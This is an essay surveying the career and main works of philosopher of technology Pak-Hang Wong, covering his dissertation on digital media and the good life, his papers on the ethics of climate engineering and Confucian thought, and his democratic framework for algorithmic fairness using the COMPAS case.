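# Pak-Hang Wong: Career and Main Works in the Ethics of Technology and AI

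## Who is Pak-Hang Wong, and how did his career develop?

Pak-Hang Wong is a philosopher of technology from Hong Kong who writes on the ethics of digital media, algorithms and artificial intelligence, often drawing on Confucian thought. He received his doctorate from the University of Twente in the Netherlands in 2012 and has held research posts in Oxford, Hong Kong and Hamburg. He worked on AI ethics in industry from 2020 to 2023 and now teaches at Hong Kong Baptist University.

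Philosophers of technology study what technologies are, how they shape human life and how we should judge them. Most people in the field reject the idea that a tool is neutral until someone puts it to good or bad use. In a well-known example, the American philosopher Albert Borgmann compared the household hearth with central heating. The hearth gave a family warmth, a place to gather and chores to share, while central heating provides only the warmth. Nobody has wronged anyone, but the way people live has changed, and philosophers of technology ask whether the change is for the better.

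Information and computer ethics, a narrower field that is older than "AI ethics", studies the moral questions that computers and digital networks raise. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was writing about such questions around 1950, and the name "computer ethics" dates from the 1970s. When Wong surveyed the field in his dissertation, *Net Recommendation* (2012), its usual topics were privacy, surveillance, piracy, intellectual property and the digital divide (the gap between people with and without access to these technologies). He thought the field too rarely asked whether digital media make a life go well, and he took up that question in the dissertation.

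### Hong Kong and Twente

Before he turned to the ethics of technology, Wong graduated in philosophy and history from the University of Hong Kong, according to *Pak-Hang Wong*, a contributor's note in the Catalan journal IDEES. His 2005 thesis there was about proper names. The online directory PhilPeople lists it as *Names and assertions: Soames's Millian Descriptivism* but doesn't give the degree, which was presumably a master's.

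An old puzzle concerns the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", which both refer to the planet Venus. Millians hold that a name means only the thing it names, which makes it hard to explain how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" could be informative. Descriptivists hold that a name is a disguised description, such as "the bright object in the evening sky". That explains why the sentence is informative, but Venus would still have been Hesperus if it had never shone in the evening. Scott Soames, an American philosopher of language, keeps the Millian account of what a name means but argues that what speakers assert when they use it can include descriptions.

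Wong's published profiles do not cover the next three years. In the summer of 2008 he arrived at Twente, by his own account "knowing practically nothing about philosophy and ethics of technology". He says he was then an "analytic" philosopher who disregarded other traditions, and he credits his new colleagues with changing his mind.

Philip Brey, who supervised Wong's dissertation, had given him a place on "Evaluating the Cultural Quality of New Media", a project funded by the Dutch research council NWO. Brey is a philosopher of technology best known in computer ethics for arguing that a system's design can carry moral values that its users never notice. The Twente department specialises in studying how technologies shape people's actions and choices, and how ethicists can get involved while engineers are still designing them. Mark Coeckelbergh and Aimee van Wynsberghe, who both went on to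 write widely on robots and AI, were among the colleagues who read Wong's drafts.

Wong thanks two people from outside Twente, Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, for drawing him into intercultural information ethics, the part of information and computer ethics that concerns how its norms should deal with differences between cultures. Ess, an American philosopher then at Aarhus University, wanted the field to find shared answers to the ethical problems of digital networks while letting local traditions survive. He later sat on Wong's doctoral committee. Capurro, born in Uruguay and long based in Germany, helped to found information ethics and proposed a study of messages and messengers that he called "angeletics". In a 2011 chapter listed by PhilPeople, Wong compared angeletics with Alvin Goldman's social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things through one another.

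Wong defended the dissertation on 8 June 2012. By then he had already placed material from four of its parts with journals.

### Oxford and the ethics of climate engineering

Wong next worked at Oxford. The earliest evidence is a seminar recording, Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Virtuous Climate Making*, which went online on 3 July 2013. His working paper of April 2014 lists him as a Research Fellow at both the Institute for Science, Innovation and Society and the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. A preprint of his article on "playing God" gives his title as "research fellow on climate geoengineering governance", and the March 2015 journal version lists him as an associate fellow. None of these sources includes the dates he arrived or left.

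The work was part of the Climate Geoengineering Governance project, funded by two British research councils. Climate engineering, or geoengineering, means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for instance by spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Wong approached the subject as a philosopher of technology. In the 2013 talk, he treated climate engineering as a large technical system, like a power grid, whose results nobody can predict well and which no single person controls. He argued that judging individual decisions or outcomes works badly for such systems, and proposed a form of virtue ethics that evaluates the whole process and extends agency to nonhuman things.

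His first paper on geoengineering, *The Public and Geoengineering Decision-Making*, is in a 2013 journal issue but appeared online in early 2014. It uses Confucian political philosophy to explain why the public should have a part in decisions about geoengineering. *Consenting to Geoengineering* followed online in June 2015 and in print in 2016. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for climate engineering research, researchers should ideally get the prior informed consent of the people affected. Wong asks what "consent" could mean when everyone is affected.

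Explicit consent, where each person says yes, would require asking everyone alive and people who don't exist yet, and anyone who refused would still have to live in the same atmosphere. Implied consent infers a yes from what people have accepted elsewhere, such as another technology of similar risk. This requires an objective scale of risk, and it gives the decision to whoever sets that scale. Hypothetical consent looks at what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Nobody has to be asked, which makes it easy to obtain but also makes it unclear why it should bind anyone. People would also have to accept the conditions first, which is a lot to expect under reasonable pluralism, John Rawls's term for the lasting disagreement of reasonable people about values and the good life.

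Wong's main point is about politics. People who insist on explicit consent are relying on an ideal of participatory democracy, often without saying so. Someone who prefers representative democracy might settle for hypothetical consent to the institution that decides. So the charge that sulphate spraying is undemocratic because nobody can opt out assumes an answer to a question that is still open. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it

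 leaves a government that wants to know whether it may go ahead without an answer. Wong describes two ways to proceed, starting from a theory of democracy or starting from the technology and the beliefs of the people concerned, and he declines to choose between them. The argument has since moved on to whose refusal counts. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, hold that others may override a refusal when it comes from the main contributors to the emissions behind the crisis.

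Toby Svoboda and Peter Irvine had doubted that anyone could design a fair scheme to compensate people harmed by geoengineering. Wong set out to answer them in *Compensation for Geoengineering Harms and No-Fault Climate Change Compensation* (2014), written with Tom Douglas and Julian Savulescu, who were philosophers at the Uehiro Centre.

One doubt was about who should pay, because each of the familiar rules is unfair in some cases. "The polluter pays" would charge a poor island state that joined a climate engineering deployment to save itself from the rising sea. "Those able to pay should pay" would charge a rich state that had argued against the scheme. Wong and colleagues reply that the polluter rule is unfair in the same way to a poor former colony that industrialises fast to escape poverty, a case that doesn't involve climate engineering. The problem is therefore general, and writers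 on climate ethics already deal with it by combining the rules.

The other doubt was that it may be scientifically impossible to trace a particular drought to the spraying. The three authors therefore propose a general climate fund that would pay for any climate harm beyond the victim's control, whatever caused it. They imagine two equally deadly droughts, one caused by a neighbouring state's sulphate programme and one by a volcano, and find it unfair to compensate only the victims of the first. Each state would pay in a small share of its GDP, with rich states contributing more, and victims might get something closer to basic social security than to full compensation for their losses.

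This is a real drawback, because a farmer ruined by another state's deliberate act would receive the same modest sum as one ruined by an eruption, and many people will think the first farmer has the stronger claim. The paper concedes in a footnote that one can reject its view of fairness on this ground, and it doesn't defend that view further.

*Maintenance Required* (2014) is a short paper about what happens after climate engineering is deployed. Most of the literature concerned whether it is permissible and how to share its costs and harms. Wong points out that someone also has to maintain and monitor every technique, possibly for generations, and asks who should do it. He argues that neither starting the work nor controlling the equipment creates, by itself, a duty to continue it.

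Wong argues that deploying climate engineering is a long process rather than a single event. In his view, anyone who treats upkeep as just another burden to share out has already accepted this. Other writers had discussed the danger of a sudden halt, but mainly as a reason not to begin. Wong adds that later generations would inherit an obligation to engineer the climate, on top of any risks, though he doesn't say who should carry the duty.

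The last of these arguments is the most distinctively his. Clive Hamilton, an Australian ethicist, had objected that climate engineers "play God" by entering a domain beyond humanity's rightful place. In *Confucian Environmental Ethics, Climate Engineering, and the "Playing God" Argument* (2015), Wong answers that the objection depends on a sharp line between humans and nature, which Confucians do not draw. Their ideal is the unity of humanity and heaven, which they understand as harmony, a balance of different things in which none dominates. He argues that nature has no moral capacities of its own, so people may have to step in when it fails them. He cites the story in the *Mencius* of Yu, who dredged channels to lead the floodwaters to the sea so that people could live on the plains.

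The restrictions are severe. Only deeply virtuous people may take on this role, and there are few of them. A scheme must support the climate system, not replace it, and people must also correct the moral failings that caused the damage. Wong doubts that Confucians would approve of engineering the climate in practice, so he and Hamilton may well reach the same conclusion about whether to do it. They still disagree about whether a scheme run by good people would be a trespass. In *Climate Engineering and the Playing God Critique* (2017), Hartman likewise finds the objection logically weak but thinks it raises serious questions about the virtue of the would-be engineers, a view close to Wong's.

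Wong also kept up the interest in well-being he brought from Twente. He co-edited *Well-Being in Contemporary Society* (2015), a collection in which psychologists, economists, sociologists, philosophers and development researchers discuss how globalisation, consumerism and new technologies affect well-being.

### Hamburg, industry and the return to Hong Kong

His Hong Kong post in these years is the least documented part of his career. GOTOpia's speaker profile, *Pak-Hang Wong*, mentions academic positions in Oxford and Hong Kong between his doctorate and 2017. IDEES also mentions them, but without dates, and neither source gives his job title or employer in Hong Kong. The order in which they list the cities suggests that Hong Kong came second, and the post there may have overlapped with his Oxford associate fellowship.

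In 2017 Wong joined the Ethics in Information Technology group at the University of Hamburg as a Research Associate. The group is part of the department of informatics, and the university describes its subject as the ethical, legal, social and political implications of information technologies and big data practices. Its head, Judith Simon, had taken up her chair that February, according to re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. Simon has a master's degree in psychology and a doctorate in philosophy, and much of her work concerns trust and knowledge in digital systems. According to the University of Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Judith Simon*, she was vice chair of the German Ethics Council until June 2026, when she joined the scientific panel for the European Union's AI Act.

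Wong's papers on fair and trustworthy algorithms come from this period. He and Simon also wrote a short essay on what "ethics" means in the ethics of AI, which the University of Hamburg's *New Article* (2020) announced that February.

He put some of his views more bluntly in Görlach's undated interview, *Technology, AI and ethics*, which must date from 2018 or later because it mentions the Cambridge Analytica scandal. He complains that critics of algorithms always target companies and developers and leave out users. He says users share responsibility for the results because their Google searches affect what other people find. He compares algorithms to public policies, which also limit what people can do, but says the public can often challenge a policy and rarely an algorithm. He also compares AI to climate change, whose harm people ignored for years before taking it seriously. He admits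 that changing a system takes technical knowledge, but thinks it also takes people who are willing to try.

From 2020 to 2023 Wong worked outside the university as an "AI and Data Ethics practitioner", according to *Wong Pak-Hang*, from the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT), which doesn't name his employer. He spoke on "Trustworthy AI" at Hong Kong Baptist University on 1 April 2023, and the conference programme lists him as a member of Zalando SE, the Berlin online fashion retailer. These sources don't show whether he spent all three years at Zalando or what his work there involved. He continued to publish during this period, including *Harmonious Technology* (2021), a volume on Confucian ethics of technology that he edited with Tom Wang.

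He has since joined Hong Kong Baptist University as an assistant professor in the Academy of Chinese, History, Religion and Philosophy. INSEIT describes his return to academia as recent but gives no date. The conference programme suggests that he returned after April 2023. His research covers algorithmic harm, the intercultural ethics of technology, and epistemic rights, which protect people as knowers, for example in what they can learn and be told. He also sits on INSEIT's board.

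## What did his dissertation argue about digital media and the good life?

"Recommendation" in the title of *Net Recommendation* means advice on how to live with digital media, not the automated recommendation of videos or products online. Wong adapted the phrase from "Net criticism", the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink's name for engaged argument about the internet that avoids both utopian and dystopian visions. He wanted to argue in Lovink's manner without the hostility that "criticism" suggests. He also liked "recommendation" because questions about the good life often concern things people are free to do or leave alone. For example, people have no duty to read long books and do nothing wrong by scrolling through the evening, but one may still be better for them than the other.

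The dissertation treats the neglect of the good life in computer ethics as part of a wider tendency among moral and political philosophers to ask what is right or just and leave aside the question "how should I live?" Wong borrows the German philosopher Axel Honneth's point that something can be wrong with a society even if it breaks no principle of justice. He attributes the neglect to two widely held ideas.

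Wong discusses two ideas that seem to justify silence about the good life. One is reasonable pluralism, from which Rawls concluded that political argument should rest on what everyone can accept and leave out individual views of the good life. The other is the idea of the person as autonomous and rational. If adults have sole authority over their own lives, and do no wrong in living them, others seem to have no reason to comment. Wong thinks neither idea justifies silence, because digital media are plainly changing how people live. He had already made a similar complaint about intercultural information ethics in *The 'Good Life' in Intercultural Information Ethics*, a 2010 article listed on PhilPeople.

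### Starting from what people already value

A philosopher could try to fill the gap by applying a theory of well-being, but Wong objects that these theories are too general to guide particular people. Hedonists say a life goes well when it contains much pleasure and little pain. Desire theorists say it goes well when people get what they want, and objective list theorists name goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that improve any life. A hedonist can say that a social network is good for people if they enjoy it, but not why they enjoy it or how to persuade them to use it differently. If two ways of using it rate equally well by the hedonist's standard, the theory provides no basis for choosing between them. Wong doesn't reject the theories, but he thinks they need to be supplemented from another source.

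Wong draws on Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher who distinguished two kinds of social critic. The disconnected critic steps outside society, like "a man from Mars", and judges it by standards meant for everybody. The connected critic argues as a member of the society, using values its members already hold, and complains that they aren't living up to those values. Walzer preferred the second kind, partly because people respond better to values they recognise. He also thought that critics who want results but use unfamiliar standards will be tempted to manipulate or coerce people, and that claims to universal truth tend to shut down arguments that ought to continue.

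Wong turns this into a method for judging digital media, the Walzerian approach, and lists five features. It is hermeneutical, because the researcher interprets views of the good life that people already hold and assumes they have some merit. It is a form of immanent critique, because the researcher criticises a practice by the standards of the people involved in it. It is participatory, because researchers are supposed to join current debates and respond promptly. It is empirical, because researchers start from what people say and do, and pluralistic, because they expect societies to differ. Wong doesn't rule out universal values, but he doesn't assume them from the start. *A Walzerian Approach to ICTs and the Good Life* (2012) is an abridged version of this chapter; "ICTs" stands for information and communication technologies.

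The dissertation analyses prudential appraisals, which are judgements that something is good or bad for a person's life, as distinct from morally right or just. Wong counts only appraisals backed by reasons, and he prefers popular books to scholarly ones as sources because writers who want to persuade a large public have to appeal to values it shares. A book that resonates with many readers is therefore evidence of those values.

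Wong separates three parts of an appraisal: its factual claims, its assumptions about what technology is, and its values. Suppose someone says the web is bad for us because it ruins concentration. The claim may be false, or it may wrongly treat users as passive. It may also be true but matter little to a reader who doesn't care much about concentration. Wong's own readings deal only with the values.

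Wong uses the idea of "practical identity" to explain why such a judgement should move anyone. The term comes from the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard and means the description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living, for example as a friend or a member of a religion. Korsgaard held that obligations come from what such an identity forbids, and that people who violate the identities most important to them lose their sense of who they are. This is too severe for advice, because someone may have equally good reasons to spend the evening catching up with distant friends online and to spend it with a book. If both were obligations, she would betray herself whichever she chose. Wong therefore adds that a practical identity includes ideals people strive for, and that these ideals give recommendations their force. People who ignore a good recommendation may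 feel some regret, but they don't lose their integrity.

He then argues that these ideals belong to particular cultures. He relies on the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who observed that people learn what words like "love" and "anger" mean by talking with those who bring them up. Wong concludes that, because people acquire their ideals through language and conversation, judgements about the good life are specific to a society and must use the ideals available there.

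This is the weakest step in the method. Children also learn arithmetic by talking with the people around them, but arithmetic holds elsewhere too. Wong himself allows that people can give up the ideals they grew up with and adopt another culture's, so where an ideal comes from can't determine whom it may guide. He can still conclude, more modestly, that anyone who wants to give useful advice should first find out what people care about. That is enough for his reading of Western debates, but he needs the stronger claim when he turns to China.

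Another objection is that a critic who uses only a society's own values can't challenge the dominant ones. Wong replies that this treats communities as fixed. They change through contact with others, and Walzer's connected critic may bring home ideas from abroad, provided he ties them to something local. Wong answers the related charge of relativism by appealing to Walzer's "thin" morality, a minimal set of norms that many cultures share and that outsiders can use to condemn things like slavery and murder. He adds that the stakes are lower here than in debates about justice, because people who fail to live as well as they could haven't wronged anybody.

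These are decent replies for a society where people debate openly, but they are less convincing where a government decides which arguments get published. Dissenting values may well exist there, but a researcher who relies on published opinion will have trouble finding them.

### Six writers on Web 2.0

"Web 2.0" was the name for websites whose users supply much of the content, such as wikis and social networks. It prompted many popular books, and Wong asks what idea of the self makes each of them persuasive. He takes three possible answers from Taylor and the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Ulrich Beck. The disengaged self is an Enlightenment ideal of someone who is disciplined, reasons independently and takes responsibility. The expressive self comes from the Romantics, who thought each person has a unique inner nature to discover and express. The reflexive self belongs to recent decades,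 in which people can no longer rely on tradition for their identity and have to keep choosing and revising their life stories.

Andrew Keen's *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007) attacks Web 2.0 for letting anonymous amateurs crowd out experts and the institutions that check their work. Wong traces this criticism to the disengaged self. Expertise takes years of self-discipline, and anonymity lets people avoid answering for what they write.

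Clay Shirky took the opposite side in *Here Comes Everybody* and *Cognitive Surplus*. He argued that cheap online tools let groups organise without managers, and that people could put their free time into shared projects instead of passive consumption. Wong points out that an autonomous person has a right to share but no duty to, while Shirky comes close to making participation a duty. Shirky's argument therefore suits the disengaged self less well than its apparent defence of individual freedom suggests. Wong thinks it makes more sense if people are what Beck and his colleagues called "quasi-subjects", whose decisions depend on their networks and help to shape everyone else's.

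Wong finds a different ideal, the expressive self, behind the views of three other critics of digital media, since each fears a loss of individuality and authenticity. In *The Shallows* (2010), Nicholas Carr valued sustained reading because it helps people form their own ideas, and complained that the internet makes such reading difficult. Sherry Turkle, in *Alone Together* (2011), thought constant connection spreads emotional attention too thin and leaves young people little private space in which to develop. Jaron Lanier objected in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) to treating a crowd as a single mind and people as its components.

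In *I Live in the Future & Here's How It Works* (2010), Nick Bilton accepted much of Carr's description of reading online but wasn't alarmed by it. He thought that multitasking suits a world with too much information, just as deep reading suited a world of books. Carr and Bilton disagree about which mental abilities are worth having, so more data about attention spans wouldn't settle their dispute. Wong classes Bilton's view under the reflexive self.

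Wong uses the idea of the reflexive self inconsistently, though. He introduces it through Giddens as a calculating planner, which he says resembles an extreme form of the disengaged self, but when he applies it to Shirky and Bilton, it no longer values rational deliberation and copes by "reflex". Giddens meant something close to the opposite, that people constantly examine what they do in the light of new information. Shirky's enthusiasm for improvising without a plan fits Giddens's description rather badly.

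Keen argues that Web 2.0 promotes amateurism, that amateurism is bad, and that Web 2.0 is therefore bad. Wong calls arguments of this kind incomplete even when both premises are true, because they leave out the idea of the self that makes amateurism bad. This is too strong as a point about logic, since an argument needs only true premises and a valid inference. But it is a fair point about persuasion, because readers with a different ideal of the self will reject the premise that amateurism is bad.

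Wong would rather people asked who they should be in a world full of digital media. He offers no definitive answer but thinks the answer depends partly on politics. Charles Ess had linked print and literacy to the individualistic self that democracy relies on, and digital communication to a self spread across many relationships. People who want to live in a democracy therefore have a reason to keep some of the older habits. Wong also takes seriously the suggestion that digital media have become part of how people understand themselves. If so, ideals that sharply separate people from their tools look out of date, and he proposes combining values from the different selves. His proposal is sensible but vague, and Carr and Bilton could not use it to decide which habits to keep. He returned to these readings in a 2013 article, *From Culture 2.0 to a Network State of Mind*.

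### The Confucian self and China's internet

All three selves have European roots, so Wong doubts that they can explain how people elsewhere judge digital media. He rejects the view that every society becomes modern by becoming more Western. Following the sociologist Peter Wagner, he treats modernity as a condition in which people see themselves as acting for themselves and the world as something they can understand. Societies interpret that condition through their own traditions, and he thinks the main one in China is Confucian. His account of Confucianism rests on three ideas, which he also set out in *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (2012), an early attempt at a general Confucian ethics of technology.

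Dao, "the Way", is the principle that orders the universe, and it includes how people ought to live. Confucians therefore don't separate living well from living rightly as sharply as many Western philosophers do. According to the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, wealth isn't worth having if getting it means departing from the Way.

Harmony is how people follow the Way in their dealings with one another. The Confucian classics compare it to cooking and music, where different elements complement each other. It differs from agreement or giving in for the sake of peace. The *Analects* contrasts the gentleman, who harmonises, with the petty person, who merely agrees.

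Confucians think people have to achieve personhood. Human beings are born with the potential to become persons and realise it through their relationships, above all in the family. Each role has its own proper conduct and attitudes, which people learn by practice. Wong discusses this training in his later work on ritual. In the Confucian view, a parent who gives a child no love or guidance has failed as a person, and people can lose their personhood at any age.

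Together, these ideas describe a good life with no fixed end point. Someone living it keeps adjusting to the people around her rather than trying to maximise pleasure or anything else, and she may have to give up some of what she wants for the sake of her family or community.

Wong looks for signs that people still think this way. His strongest evidence is a survey by Ip Po Keung. At least nine in ten respondents counted health, a good family life, good relationships and satisfactory work as part of happiness, and 65% agreed that more wealth brings more happiness. But many people outside the Confucian world would probably give similar answers, and Ip found little moral content in the modern idea of personal happiness. Wong replies that the moral content may appear in a separate set of questions about national well-being, because Confucians don't sharply divide private from public life. This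 is possible, but it can't be established from the survey.

Wong then applies this account to Chinese internet policy. In early 2010 Google threatened to leave China over censorship and cyber-attacks, and the US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, gave a speech on internet freedom. Later that year the Chinese government set out its position in a white paper, *The Internet in China*. Wong analyses Communist Party policy documents and opinion pieces from *Guangming Daily*, a major Party newspaper, and argues that Confucian values underlie both. If he is right, foreign critics who apply liberal standards are disconnected critics in Walzer's sense, and whether the internet is good or bad has a different answer in China.

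Official documents may not show what a culture values. Wong generally defends his method by arguing that writers must appeal to shared values to persuade. This works for Keen and Shirky, whose readers could choose other books. A ruling party also has some need to persuade, but it can forbid people to answer. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Wong says governments should be open about the ideals behind their internet policies so that people can compare them with their own. He thus accepts that a government's ideals may differ from the public's, and in that case the policy alone can't be evidence of what the public values.

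Wong also has a historical reply. The reformers of the May Fourth Movement around 1920 blamed Confucianism for China's weakness, and Mao tried to replace it with communist values. Wong argues that both remained Confucian underneath, because the reformers had the traditional scholar's anxiety for the country and Maoism kept the stress on the collective and on moral exemplars. This would explain how a communist party could write Confucian policy. But the argument also makes his thesis very hard to refute, because if even attacks on Confucianism count as Confucian, it is unclear what evidence could show that its influence had faded.

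Still, Wong's reading doesn't have to favour the government. "Harmonious society" was an official slogan in these years, and Chinese internet users joked that a deleted post had "been harmonised". Wong's account of harmony supports their complaint, because deleting opposing views produces sameness, which the *Analects* treats as the mark of a petty person. A connected critic who found somewhere to publish could therefore attack censorship using the value the government claimed to serve. This possibility is the best evidence that criticism from within can challenge those in power.

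In *Confucian Values and the Internet: A Potential Conflict* (2003), the American philosopher Mary Bockover took a different view, arguing that the internet carries Western values, especially individual free expression, that clash with the Confucian idea of people as formed by their relationships. If so, an internet built on Confucian values would at best be an awkward mix of the two. Wong responded in *Confucian Social Media: An Oxymoron?* (2013). According to its abstract on PhilPeople, he considered Bockover's paper the most direct treatment of the issue but thought later developments made it worth reexamining.

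In the dissertation, Wong also finds an apparent incompatibility between social media and a Confucian life, though he thinks it may be possible to resolve. His account of personhood suggests that the problem arises because Confucians owe different conduct to a parent, a friend and a superior, while a typical social network shows all of them the same post and may call them all "friends". A site that let people treat these relationships differently would remove some of the difficulty. The conflict Bockover describes would then depend on how people design and govern particular services. China's heavily controlled internet also suggests that the technology doesn't bring liberal values everywhere.

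### Why philosophers may recommend

In the last chapter, also published as *Technology, Recommendation and Design: On Being a 'Paternalistic' Philosopher*, Wong answers an objection to his whole project, that philosophers who tell the public how to live with digital media seem to be claiming to know what is good for other people. He accepts that this is paternalistic, but argues that paternalism is unavoidable in a life shaped by technology. A video site influences how its users spend the evening whether it plays the next clip automatically or stops after each one. If philosophers keep quiet, other people will still steer the public, so the worry about paternalism is not enough to justify silence.

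Some philosophers had already accepted that technology steers people and wanted to improve how it does so. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a colleague of Wong's at Twente, proposed that ethicists examine how designers build moral choices into objects. Wong is sympathetic but notes that the public has no say in most design decisions. He wants philosophers to make public recommendations as well, and to base them on values their audience already holds. He thinks this also reduces the worry about paternalism.

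The argument from inevitability is weaker than it looks. Some noise is unavoidable in a city, for example, but that doesn't make it acceptable to add more. Wong's point about design gives philosophers a better defence, because people can argue with or ignore advice much more easily than a default setting. But if people are free to ignore the advice, it is doubtful that giving it is paternalistic.

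## What did he argue about fair and trustworthy algorithms, in Hamburg and after?

In his dissertation, Wong had complained that the public has no say in most design decisions. In Hamburg he returned to this complaint, this time about algorithms. Courts, employers and lenders were using them to predict how people would behave, and some of the resulting decisions could put people in jail. Researchers in algorithmic fairness were studying when such decisions treat people and groups fairly. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong (2020) argued that these researchers can't settle what "fair" means by themselves, because the question is political. He also posted an earlier manuscript, noting that the final version contains substantial changes. The published abstract has the same main thesis and framework as the manuscript, though details of the argument may differ.

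### The dispute over COMPAS

Many US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Judges see its scores when they decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who stayed free of arrest for two years, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants "high risk" 1.9 times as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

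Both findings were correct because the two sides measured different things. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls ProPublica's standard "separation", which requires every group to have the same rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders. Northpointe's standard is "sufficiency", which requires that people with the same prediction reoffend at the same rate in every group. Wong's manuscript calls ProPublica's standard "disparate treatment" and Northpointe's "disparate impact", which is confusing because disparate impact in US law means that a neutral rule burdens one group more than others, and that was closer to ProPublica's complaint.

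A tool can rarely meet both standards. Suppose it scores two groups of 1,000 people, and more people reoffend in group A than in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (about 17%) |

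The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in either group. Yet among people who would never reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

This follows from the arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders it flags is then

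*t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, only *p* can make their false alarm rates differ, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B. A court could equalize the rates by flagging another 160 people in group B who would not reoffend. But then only 180 of the 460 people flagged there would reoffend, about 39%, and a flag would no longer indicate the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

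The conflict disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if the tool never makes a mistake. Neither is likely in practice.

### From the arithmetic to politics

Wong uses this result to argue against what he calls the technical view of algorithmic fairness. On that view, researchers take a definition of fairness and build it into an algorithm while losing as little accuracy as possible. This works only if everyone already agrees on the definition, but the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had counted 21 definitions by 2018, and philosophers have long disagreed about fairness too.

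Anti-discrimination law could supply a definition of fairness, but Wong thinks it would be incomplete and slow to change. Algorithms can sort people by patterns unrelated to race, sex or any other trait the law protects.

He also borrows Narayanan's point that different measures serve different people. A judge wants to know how many of the people flagged will reoffend, while a minority defendant wants to know whether the tool is more likely to flag him by mistake. In the example, a harmless member of group A gains nothing from flags being equally accurate in both groups.

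Fairness measures can also conflict with accuracy. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that making COMPAS meet certain fairness measures would mean releasing more defendants who are likely to commit violent crimes. People who fear those crimes could call that unfair to them. Choosing a measure therefore also means choosing who bears which risks, and Wong appeals to the democratic principle that people should have a part in making decisions that significantly affect them.

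The impossibility result shows that somebody has to choose, but one choice could still be right. The philosopher Brian Hedden, for example, has argued that most of the statistical measures aren't requirements of fairness, and if so, a tool that fails them need not be unfair. Wong admits that the result is no "knock-down argument" against the technical view. His framework also assumes that the disagreement is intractable and that more than one choice is justifiable. His argument therefore depends largely on reasonable pluralism, while the mathematics shows that nobody can escape the disagreement by giving every side what it wants.

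Binns (2017) had argued in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that people who make decisions with algorithms owe those affected a justification, and had used the democratic ideal of public reason to say what kind. Wong instead starts from conflicts within algorithmic fairness and proposes a particular procedure for dealing with them.

### A procedure borrowed from healthcare

The procedure is accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for decisions about healthcare. Even a rich country can't pay for every treatment, and people disagree about which patients should come first. Daniels and Sabin found no principle precise enough to settle such cases, so they proposed four conditions on how the decisions are made. Meeting these conditions is meant to give a patient who doesn't get a treatment sufficient reason to accept the decision as fair.

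Wong thinks algorithmic fairness raises the same problem, because people make reasonable claims that can't all be met and someone still has to decide between them. In both fields, the decision is often made by a private company, which answers to its shareholders first.

The publicity condition requires decision-makers to publish their choice of fairness measure and their reasons for it. Northpointe did this, but only after ProPublica's criticism. Wong adds that they must also explain in plain language what the algorithm does and which groups stand to gain or lose. If a company fails to do so, he considers its use of the algorithm illegitimate. This is demanding because companies may not have, or may not be allowed to have, the data on race or religion they would need. Wong acknowledges the difficulty and cites proposed ways around it.

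The relevance condition requires reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. Critics had complained that Daniels and Sabin never say clearly who counts as fair-minded, so Wong turns to the philosopher Gabriele Badano, who would replace this condition with "full acceptability". It requires decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Reasonable people here are those who want decisions that others with the same aim could also accept. Since any decision will leave some people worse off, decision-makers must choose the option that is most acceptable to those who find it least acceptable. Under this condition, a court couldn't dismiss a wrongly flagged defendant's complaint by saying that the system is efficient overall.

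The amendment helps, but it doesn't settle the COMPAS case. A person who spends weeks in jail after being wrongly flagged as high risk has a strong complaint, and so does the victim of someone the court released. Wong concedes that full acceptability alone isn't enough to decide between competing claims.

The revision and appeals condition gives people a way to challenge a decision and have it changed when new evidence or arguments appear. Wong thinks this is especially urgent for algorithms because researchers are still learning what the different measures do. The regulative condition requires public regulation to make sure companies meet the other three.

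A simpler way to involve the public would be to ask people what they prefer, as Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did when they let people vote on which facts about a person an algorithm could fairly use. Wong accepts that this is open to the public in an important sense, but objects that it only adds up preferences. Suppose most voters think it fair to use the criminal records of a defendant's relatives. A poll would just record that opinion, whereas in a discussion they would have to defend it to someone whose brother is in prison, and some might change their minds. Wong thinks that giving and answering reasons in this way shows respect for people and lets them learn from those the algorithm harms.

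Discussion often ends without agreement, though, and then the group has to vote or let somebody decide. The manuscript has no rule for this case. Polls can also improve a discussion. For example, the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. From the answers, they concluded that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify jailing them. These findings would be relevant to a panel deciding how readily COMPAS should label people "high risk."

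### Objections to the democratic answer

Wong lists several limits of his framework. Public deliberation can favour people who are good at making arguments, and the search for agreement can silence those who differ. He suggests looking to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wanted to make room for storytelling and rhetoric as well as formal argument. He also leaves open whether non-citizens should take part and whether some subjects, such as national security, should be excluded from deliberation. He says he hasn't given a full defence of the framework.

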